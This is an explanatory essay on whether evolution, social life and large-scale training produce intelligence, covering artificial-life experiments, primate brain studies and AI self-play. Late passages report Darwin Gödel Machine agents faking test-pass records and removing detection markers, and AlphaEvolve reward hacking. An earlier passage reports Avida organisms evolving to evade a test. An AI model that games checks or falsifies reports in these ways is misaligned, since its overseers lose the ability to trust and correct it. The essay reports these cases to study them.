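Bedau and others found growing activity of this kind in the fossil record. According to Yaeger, the first artificial system to show it was Channon's Geb, in 2001. Channon and Damper had been unable to interpret Geb's later organisms. The statistics can show that something useful keeps evolving, but not what it is or whether it is complex. However long a run lasts, evolution might also have stalled soon after it ended.

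Yaeger used a similar control in PolyWorld to find out whether natural selection makes brains more complex. He recorded every birth and death in a normal run, then repeated the run with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but without letting the agents' behaviour affect who reproduced or died. He measured the complexity of each agent's network as

C = H(X) − [H(x₁ | rest) + H(x₂ | rest) + … + H(xₙ | rest)]

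Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the state of the whole network, in bits, and H(x₁ | rest) is the uncertainty left about neuron 1 when we know the others' states. Take three neurons that are each on half the time. If they are independent, C is 3 − 3 = 0. If they always do the same thing, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If any two are independent but together determine the third, C is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is highest when neurons behave differently but still depend on one another.

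Selection increased brain complexity at some times, but held it steady or reduced it at others. Periods of growth coincided with better-adapted behaviour. But when Yaeger used complexity itself as the fitness function, or let it rise at random, greater complexity did not come with better behaviour. So although a fitness function that rewards complex brains is easy to write, it doesn't select for useful ones.

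Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, concluded that no single test could identify open-endedness. They divided it into four kinds: interesting new entities and interactions, improvements in the ability to evolve, major transitions such as the one from single cells to bodies, and changes in meaning. They admitted that "interesting" was vague and subjective, but they could not drop it, because one of the models they reviewed endlessly produced new entities that were all statistically similar.

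They also reported a new result from Channon, who enlarged Geb's world and raised its limit on neurons together. The most complex individuals became more complex, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in scale added the same amount of complexity. At that rate, even an enormous increase in computing power would add little. Although several of them had built such systems, Packard and colleagues concluded that no artificial-life model came close to the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

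More recent work does not overturn this conclusion. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) evolved digital cells that could form groups. They closely studied one of 40 populations, chosen for its unusual shape, and found ten distinct body forms over about 20,000 cell generations. Novelty, complexity and fitness were only loosely connected and sometimes moved in different directions, so progress in one cannot be used to measure progress in the others. The experimenters had also given extra resources to groups of up to 12 cells and penalised any line that took over more than half of the population. Bejjani and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, but they measured particular behaviours rather than open-endedness, and their typical population of miners stayed largely stable after clearing the beach. Systems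 such as ASAL let researchers calculate part of what "interesting" means, though an AI model's assessment may still differ from a person's.

### What evolved agents come to want

Unlike the agents in Geb and on Bejjani's beach, which do not learn, an agent that learns by trial and error needs a way to tell whether things are going well. If no person writes it, evolution has to supply it.

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents that each inherited two neural networks. One network chose the agent's actions, and the other, which stayed fixed throughout the agent's life, rated its situation. If an action led to a better-rated situation, the agent became more likely to repeat it. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations should get high ratings. Agents whose ratings taught them useful habits left more descendants, so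 evolution shaped what the agents liked.

An inherited preference only has to work in the conditions where it evolved. Suppose agents evolve to rate green objects highly because the edible plants are green. If a poisonous green plant then spreads, the agents will learn to seek it out, and those that learn fastest will die first.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) explain in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* why this gap can keep reopening. They call a reward aligned with evolution if an agent that maximises it also maximises its own fitness. Evolution slowly improves the alignment, but the other agents are evolving too. This changes which behaviour maximises fitness, so the inherited reward has no fixed target.

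They removed the gap by writing the reward themselves. At every time step, an agent receives

reward = k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

with one term for each living agent, including itself, where k is the share of its genes that the two have in common. An agent with two living children that each share half its genes, and no other relatives, gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When it dies, it receives a final reward based on how many copies of its genes will survive in future. Only a simulation can pay such a reward, because the program has to know every agent's genes.

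In one simple world, where relatives were exact genetic copies, behaviour went through four stages. The agents first learned to attack everyone they met. They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and violence within families rose. Next they learned to recognise and spare their relatives, and average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Lives became shorter, but the population grew.

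The reward in this experiment matched fitness by design, but it still led to a form of cannibalism that nobody asked for. Even when an agent's reward matches its fitness, that fitness can still differ from what people want from the agent.

### Goals that nobody chose

This second gap is a safety problem if evolution ever produces capable agents. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, 2020) describes a general version of the problem. People want open-ended systems because they produce things that nobody foresaw, which also makes them hard to predict and control. Similarly, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system that keeps changing may not stay aligned with human goals, even if it starts out that way. Natural selection adds a more specific worry. Evolved agents may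 be inclined to stay alive, gather resources and copy themselves, whatever else they come to want, because they descend from agents that did these things.

One reply is that the designer still controls the world, including what the agents can eat, whether they can hurt one another and when the program stops. These choices can have large effects. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage done by an attack, so that one blow no longer killed, attacks became much rarer and the population grew. A designer who wants peaceful agents could make violence useless instead of scoring peacefulness.

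This reply is convincing for existing agents, which are simple and can't affect anything outside their simulations. It is less convincing for more complex agents, because the designer has to predict what the rules will favour and notice what has evolved. Kachler and Miras wrote every rule in their prey's world but did not get prey that could escape. Channon and Damper could not tell what their later organisms were doing, even though they could inspect every neuron.

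Selection can also favour agents that evade a control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off, but then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria changed the inputs so that they no longer distinguished the test environment. Organisms then evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. They were short programs that did not understand the test, and they evolved to pass it because Ofria removed the ones that failed.

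## Evidence from biology on social life and intelligence

Channon and Damper filled Geb with other organisms, hoping that agents would become more complex by having to deal with one another. Biologists had already proposed much the same explanation for the intelligence of monkeys, apes and people. Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, suggested in 1966 that social life had shaped primate intelligence, and Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in 1976. Their idea, now called the social intelligence hypothesis, is that the hardest problems a primate faces come from other members of its group, who may help it, cheat it or compete with it.

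Human intelligence needs some such explanation because it takes so much energy to sustain. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, note that the brain makes up 2% of our body weight but uses 20% of our oxygen and 25% of our glucose.

### Why rivals might drive intelligence upwards

A nut doesn't get harder to crack when monkeys get better at cracking nuts, but a rival monkey can get harder to outwit. Suppose two monkeys divide a pile of fruit according to their social skill:

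share = own skill / (own skill + rival's skill)

Suppose also that each unit of skill needs extra brain tissue, which uses up 5% of the pile. If every monkey has a skill of 1, each gets 50% of the pile and has 45% left after feeding that tissue. A mutant with a skill of 2 gets 67% and has 57% left, so its type spreads. Once every monkey has a skill of 2, each gets 50% again, and one with a skill of 1 would get only 33%. Selection then favours a skill of 3, and so on. The competition gets harder as skill spreads, because each monkey's rivals become more skilled too.

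In this example, the race stops at a skill of 5, because a sixth unit would add 4.5% of the pile but use up 5%. Each monkey then keeps only 25% of the pile, and none has gained on its rivals. How far such a race goes therefore depends on the energy that brain tissue uses as well as on the competition.

### Brains, groups and diet

Most tests of the hypothesis compare living species. In 1992, Robin Dunbar found that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in a much larger sample that diet predicted brain size better than several measures of social life did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters.

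Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argued that most such studies had used an unsuitable statistical model. It assumed that a species adapts to a new way of life at once, so it ignored how long each species had lived that way. With a model that allowed for slow adaptation, they found that both diet and social life mattered:

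| Study | Sample | What it measured | What predicted a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1992 | 38 genera | Neocortex | Larger groups |
| DeCasien and colleagues, 2017 | 144 species | Whole brain | Diet, but not social life |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 species | Whole brain | Both a less leafy diet and a more complex social life |

The effects are modest. Body size alone explains about 80% of the variation in primate brain size. In Grabowski and colleagues' best model, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the remaining variation, or about 6% of the total. They also interpret the effect of diet differently. Leaf-eaters may have smaller brains because digesting leaves uses energy that could otherwise support a larger brain, not because fruit is harder to find than leaves.

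The answer also depends on which brain measure researchers use. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life tended to be associated with the size of the neocortex and of the whole brain, and diet with brain size relative to the body. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports a similar difference within the front of the brain. Population density, used as a measure of social difficulty, had about as large an effect as daily travel distance on one region but no significant effect on another. A study that measures only the whole brain could miss a social effect on a single region.

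None of these correlations shows the direction of causation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for another reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, group size depends on the neocortex. If so, the correlation that made the hypothesis famous may partly reflect large brains making larger groups possible, rather than group living selecting for large brains.

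### Networks evolved to play cooperation games

A simulation can test whether social problems are able to select for larger brains, because the experimenter controls everything else. McNally and colleagues evolved neural networks to play one of two games repeatedly against each other. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect, and received these points:

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
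|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One defects | 7 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator | 8 for the defector, 2 for the cooperator |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always scores higher by defecting. In the snowdrift game, a player facing a defector scores higher by cooperating, so some cooperation survives even when players have no memory.

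Each network received both players' points from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. It could evolve up to ten neurons for calculation and ten for memory. Its fitness was its average points per round minus a penalty that grew with the number of neurons, so an extra neuron raised fitness only if it added more points per round than it added to the penalty. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, with 50 networks and 50,000 generations in each run.

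Many of the networks evolved something like tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Others cooperated at first and then defected, or stopped cooperating with opponents that nearly always defected. To see whether these strategies drove an arms race, McNally and colleagues measured in each generation how strongly fitness rose with the number of neurons. In the snowdrift game, larger networks had a bigger advantage when more of the population played responsive strategies (a correlation of 0.20 for those like tit-for-tat). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. A network gains little from recognising a cooperator when almost everyone defects.

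The advantage did not keep growing. When cooperation became common enough, simple networks that always cooperated could spread, and defectors or less cooperative responsive strategies then exploited them, so cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The experiment is good evidence that social problems can select for more neurons, but only up to 20 neurons and in one game with two possible moves.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes related simulations whose agents have much more sophisticated social reasoning from the start. They infer what others are like and cooperate with those they judge to be like themselves. This led to cooperation in the evolutionary simulations, which suggests how such reasoning could be useful. But the researchers designed the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that evolution would have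 produced it.

### A model of the human brain

McNally's model can't say how large a brain should become. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built one that predicts brain and body size in kilograms, using measurements of how much energy each tissue needs. It follows females from birth and works like this:

1. A female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.
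2. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills.
3. She uses those skills to get more energy from four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair.
4. Evolution adjusts how she divides her energy at each age.

González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mix of challenges that produced the brain and body of a modern woman. In the best match, 60% of the challenges were individuals alone against nature, 30% were partners together against nature, and 10% were pairs competing with other pairs, with almost no competition between individuals. This mix produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with a real average of about 1.31.

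These percentages describe the challenges an individual faces, not how much each kind contributed to the growth of the brain. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because an animal can rely on its partner's skill and develop less of its own. With only solitary challenges, the model produces brains about as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours.

Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but with bodies too small for a human. When competition was too common, clever rivals made food so hard to get that growing a brain or a body was no longer worthwhile, and females bred early instead. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that rivals can match any gain in skill and cancel its benefit, whereas nature doesn't respond. The social intelligence hypothesis also relies on rivals responding to each other's gains, but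 here the arms race becomes too demanding to continue before it can produce a stable, human-sized brain.

The model seriously challenges the hypothesis, but it covers only part of social life. Its social skills serve only to obtain energy, and it includes no males, so nobody competes for mates. McElreath adds that because the model was fitted to humans, it does not clearly show anything about how intelligence evolved in other species.

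The human-sized brain also required that someone who already had many skills could still gain a good deal from learning another. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, since a young person can go on learning from what the whole group knows. But their model does not include culture, so this is an interpretation rather than a result.

### The same fitness function, different brains

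*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow evolution step by step. In this version, fitness depends directly only on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, which determines fertility. The adult brain still more than doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, without direct selection for brain size or skill. Genes that enlarged the brain also led to more follicles later in life, so selection for fertility enlarged the brain too.

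González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain as a by-product in this model. This is technically true because brain size does not appear in the fitness formula. But a larger brain holds more skills, which bring in energy the body can use to reproduce. When González-Forero included these indirect effects, he found that selection at first favoured larger brains.

The more useful result for anyone designing a fitness function is that the formula never changed. González-Forero obtained the adult brain and body sizes of seven human and pre-human species by changing only the mix of challenges, the way partners' skills combined and the returns from learning. The same simple criterion led to large brains in some conditions and small ones in others, as it did with people and bacteria. However, the model assumes that a larger brain can hold more skill. It offers a reason why evolution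 might favour such a brain but doesn't show how evolution could wire one to think.

The model's close match to real brain sizes is also weaker evidence than it looks. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that three of its 26 numerical settings, which fix the mix of challenges, were chosen to fit adult brain and body sizes. The fossil record is a more independent test, and the results are mixed. The model's path to modern humans fits fairly well, but its Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and its *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that real brains grew mainly within each species, and faster in more recent ones. González-Forero writes that his approach shows why the human brain could have evolved, but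 has not established why it did.

### Learning from others

Besides rivalry, social life could matter through culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another. A person who grew up without language or teaching would have a human brain but could not do algebra. Human ability could depend on culture in this way even if competition had nothing to do with the size of the human brain.

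Culture could also drive brain growth without individuals needing to outwit each other. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats it as the main alternative to social competition, because both could be self-reinforcing. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how this might work. If a group has more useful knowledge, the benefits of a brain that can store more of it come to outweigh the drawbacks, and larger brains can then add to the knowledge.

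The best-known evidence for the importance of culture comes from Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises their finding that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees with an average age of ten on tasks about the physical world, but much better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. This fits the idea that people start with a particular talent for learning from others and gain their advantage in other areas later.

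The testers in this comparison were human, which may have helped the children in the social tasks. The comparison also cannot show why the difference evolved. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* argues that the benefits people now get from cultural cooperation do not explain why our ancestors developed a taste for it when the ancestors of chimpanzees did not.

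Two species of orangutan provide a closer comparison. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with Bornean ones, which are more solitary. All of them lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatran apes were better at solving problems, as we would expect if chances to learn from others had selected for better learning in general. But this is only one pair of species, and they may differ for other reasons.

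Bumblebees show that learning from others does not require a large brain. In an experiment by Bridges and colleagues, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Then 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained demonstrator for up to 13 hours, and five of them learned to open the box.

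The demonstrators had not found the solution themselves either. They would not push the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, the same remedy that Lenski and colleagues used for EQU. Copying can spread a skill that no learner would have discovered, but someone has to discover it first, and in this experiment it was the experimenters rather than the demonstrators.

If the cultural claim is right, a designer may need accumulated knowledge more than a population of rivals. That knowledge doesn't have to come from evolved agents, since language models learn from text people have already written.

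### Social insects and solitary octopuses

Living with others is not enough to produce high intelligence. Ants and honeybees live in some of the largest societies on Earth, yet they are not among the most intelligent animals. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that simple routines govern many of their interactions. In the most integrated colonies, a worker may specialise in one task and need fewer abilities than an insect that has to do every task itself.

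Workers also have less reason to outwit one another. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* points out that sterile workers cannot compete to reproduce, so cleverness usually benefits the colony rather than the individual. The evidence on worker brains is mixed. Among some ants, workers have relatively larger brains in species with larger colonies. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* describes a proposed pattern in which the mushroom bodies, centres for learning and memory, grow as social behaviour becomes more complex, but only until advanced division of labour begins.

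These insects show that social life doesn't always lead to high intelligence, but they don't refute the more careful version of the hypothesis, which requires individuals to have partly conflicting interests. Evolving a team with a single shared score would remove that conflict, and might produce something closer to an ant colony than to a group of apes.

Octopuses challenge the hypothesis more directly. They have large brains and solve problems well, yet most live alone, die young and reproduce only once. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) published their predictions before comparing species of octopus, squid and their relatives. Larger brains were associated with living in shallow water and on the sea floor, where food is richer and the surroundings are more complex.

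Octopuses are good evidence that an animal can become clever without a social life, although they still have to deal with predators and prey that are evolving too. But no octopus has reached human-level intelligence, so they are not evidence that a solitary species could. The only lineage known to have done so was social, and we can't tell from a single case whether social life was necessary or just happened to be part of how our ancestors evolved.

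## Evidence from large AI systems trained since 2016

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Large-scale training has since produced systems far more capable than any that researchers have evolved. Developers can change the score, the opponents or the data and train a system again to see what difference it makes, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without its social life.

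Most of these systems learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each connection instead of trying random changes. This is usually much faster than evolution, but it still needs a score that separates better answers from worse ones. If every answer gets the same score, the calculation can't show which way to adjust the connections, and training stalls for the same reason that selection does.

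Success with gradient descent doesn't show that evolution would have worked with the same score, but the gap between the two methods may shrink once a system already has useful abilities. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolutionary method to improve language models with billions of connections, which had already gained nearly all of their abilities through gradient descent. The method tries random changes to all the connections and combines them according to how well each one scores. It needed only about 30 variants per round.

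### Games against copies

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, in which a system trains against current or past copies of itself. It was given the rules and began by making random moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Before each move, the program searched ahead for promising lines of play. Training then adjusted its network so that its initial estimates came closer to the moves the search selected and to the game's final result. Within a day, AlphaZero could beat a champion program in each game. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest.

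AlphaZero learned from more than the final win, draw or loss, because its search also gave the network a training target at every move. DeepMind did not have to write a function that scored good chess. However, it trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried a contest with more room for invention. They put small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the arena,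 so agents got no points for using boxes or ramps.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| First few million | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
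| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy led to the next by making the other team's existing strategy fail. For example, once the hiders had shelters, chasing no longer worked, and seekers that could climb had an advantage. Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but it continued because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. A seeker standing on a box could grip it and move with it across the floor.

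The sequence also depended on scale. The agents took about 132 million games to reach the stage with locked ramps, and they never reached it when Baker and colleagues trained them with much smaller batches of experience. The researchers think the game probably has no seventh stage.

The contest rewarded tool use, but the skills the agents learned were hard to reuse in other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks, and on three the agents did slightly better than networks that had never played. But they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games.

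### Predicting human text

A language model learns mainly by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score for that token is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. Training lowers the average loss over a vast amount of text.

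Next-token prediction loss avoids the bootstrap problem because it separates weak models from slightly less weak ones, as well as strong models from slightly stronger ones. A model that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, and learning which words are common lowers it at once. Learning grammar and facts lowers it further. Later still, a model that can multiply will do better on a passage that contains "47 × 58 =" than one that can't. Human text also covers nearly every intellectual skill. To produce complex behaviour, a short fitness function needs both this breadth and the ability to separate models at every level.

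Language models show that a simple task, predicting text, can produce complex behaviour. Social interaction may still matter, because the task is simple only if we ignore the data. People wrote the training text while arguing, teaching, joking and bargaining with one another. To predict a reply in a conversation, a model has to learn something about how one person responds to another.

Whether this supports the social claim depends on the version. Language models are a counterexample to the claim that agents must develop among rivals that respond to them, because a model learns from fixed text, which doesn't change when the model improves. They do fit well with the claim that intelligence depends on knowledge built up by a society, as they fit the cultural explanation of human ability. But developers used human text because it was plentiful. They had not compared it with an equally rich source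 that owed nothing to social life, and no such source is known. A model trained only to predict the weather might learn a lot of physics, but its score would not depend on whether it could explain any.

Predicting text also isn't the same as being intelligent. The formula rewards a model as much for predicting a writer's mistake as for predicting a correct answer, so developers train the model further with other scores. Some of these come from learned models of human preferences, and others from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

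### Rewards for correct answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method behind its reasoning model, R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started as a language model trained on text and then practised on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It got one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work, although nobody rewarded particular steps of reasoning.

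The method samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. A model that tries each question 16 times, with a 5% chance of success on each try, has a 56% chance of getting at least one correct answer. If its chance on each try is one in a million, it will get a correct answer to only about one question in 62,500. Training on text makes the first successes common enough for the model to learn from the reward.

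The reward may add new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models up to several hundred attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with rewards did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at choosing solutions they could already find.

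A model given many attempts can also find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions among the original models' attempts, but lucky guesses still make the exact comparison harder to interpret.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year by training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. After this training, the model solved some kinds of problem that it had previously failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible. Selection can only favour answers that a model already produces occasionally, but each round changes which answers those are. After many rounds, the model may produce answers that were practically impossible at the start. EQU evolved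 in Avida in a similar way, through simpler functions that selection had already preserved.

### Language models that set their own problems

DeepSeek still needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write its own problems. The model invents short programs, then has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer runs the code to check each answer.

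A correct answer earns 1. The reward for setting a problem depends on the share of attempts, s, that solve it:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward for setting a problem is 0.5 if the model solves it in half of its attempts, and 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts. Problems that the model always or never solves earn nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

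Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, instead trained a model through contests against itself in noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each side scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers then tested the model on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in this training.

| Method | Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
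|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| SPIRAL | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| SPIRAL | OctoThinker, 8B | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3, 4B | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

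B stands for billions of connections. The two methods used different tests, so only the gains within each method are comparable.

The gains depended heavily on each model's earlier training. The Qwen models without special training in reasoning gained most, and the ordinary Llama models gained little. OctoThinker, a Llama model that other researchers had trained further on mathematical text, gained four times as much as the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so it had less to gain from the games.

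A separate experiment suggests caution about the Qwen results. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards did little for other families of models. Some training may therefore bring out habits that Qwen models already have, whatever the reward measures.

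Liu and colleagues considered this possibility and trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, but the model's performance collapsed. When they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The self-play model won about half of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of continuing improvement. Because of the Red Queen effect, two players that had both stopped improving would also win about half their games against each other, so the gains on the reasoning tests are more convincing evidence.

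Much of what self-play taught Qwen3-4B about games may have been how to follow the rules and give a legal move. Before training, it won fewer games of poker and noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player that moved at random. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across those games and three new ones. The standard instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B won 57.6% without any self-play.

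Despite its name, Absolute Zero used models that had already trained on huge amounts of human text and code, though it added no problems written by people. Starting from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an average score of 46.8. Two models trained from the same version on human-written mathematics problems reached 46.3 and 48.6, so problems the model wrote itself worked about as well as human ones. A successor, SPICE, bases its questions on human documents, which supply facts the model didn't invent. One copy of the model reads a document and writes questions about it, and another answers them without seeing the document.

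### Evolution with language models

Some recent systems use evolution, with a language model in place of random mutation. Random changes usually break a computer program, but a language model can generate changes that at least make sense. These systems still need a fitness function to determine which changes to keep.

Users of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, describe a problem, supply a simple program that tries to solve it and usually write the code that scores each new version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this code the fitness function. One task was to fit as many spheres as possible around another of the same size, all touching it without overlapping. The Decoder reports that AlphaEvolve fitted 593 in eleven dimensions, more than anyone had before. It also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 grids of numbers with 48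 multiplications, where repeated use of a well-known method from 1969 takes 49. Google has used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, in chip design and in training the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

A computer can check each of the mathematical results exactly, but writing a good scoring function was still hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing the first results. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten had reported a similar difficulty with their fish, but AlphaEvolve's users were more likely to succeed because they could at least recognise a valid answer.

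Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns users that AlphaEvolve may exploit a score in several ways. If the score is the sum of three terms, AlphaEvolve may raise one and ignore the others. If the penalty for breaking a rule is only a few points, it may break the rule and gain more elsewhere. It may also find an input that makes the scoring program return a wrong result. Google Cloud suggests putting the scoring code where the language model can't see it and checking any program that finishes within microseconds, because such a program has probably stored the answer instead of computing it.

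*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved agents that write code, starting with one agent built on a fixed language model. To produce a child, an agent read records of its own failures and chose what to improve in its own program. Agents were more likely to become parents if they had higher scores on programming problems and fewer children.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions and chose the best. They also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, with which the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. But all the agents relied on a language model that could already program.

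Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes two exploits. In the first, an agent wrote a fake record saying that it had tested its code and the tests had passed, and later treated the record as genuine. The developers then scored agents on whether they had invented such results, and added special markers to detect invented ones. In the second exploit, some agents removed the markers despite an instruction not to, and one got a perfect score. The developers noticed because they could trace every change to the program.

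*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that measures fitness in a way closer to biology. It guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent that scores badly can count as fit if its descendants succeed. It still uses the programming tests to judge their success.

Competition can replace a fixed set of tests. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and altered the programs. In each round, the newest program had to beat all the earlier winners. A battle between N programs has N points, spread evenly over its length and shared at each moment among the programs still running. If one of two programs crashes the other halfway through,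 it gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5.

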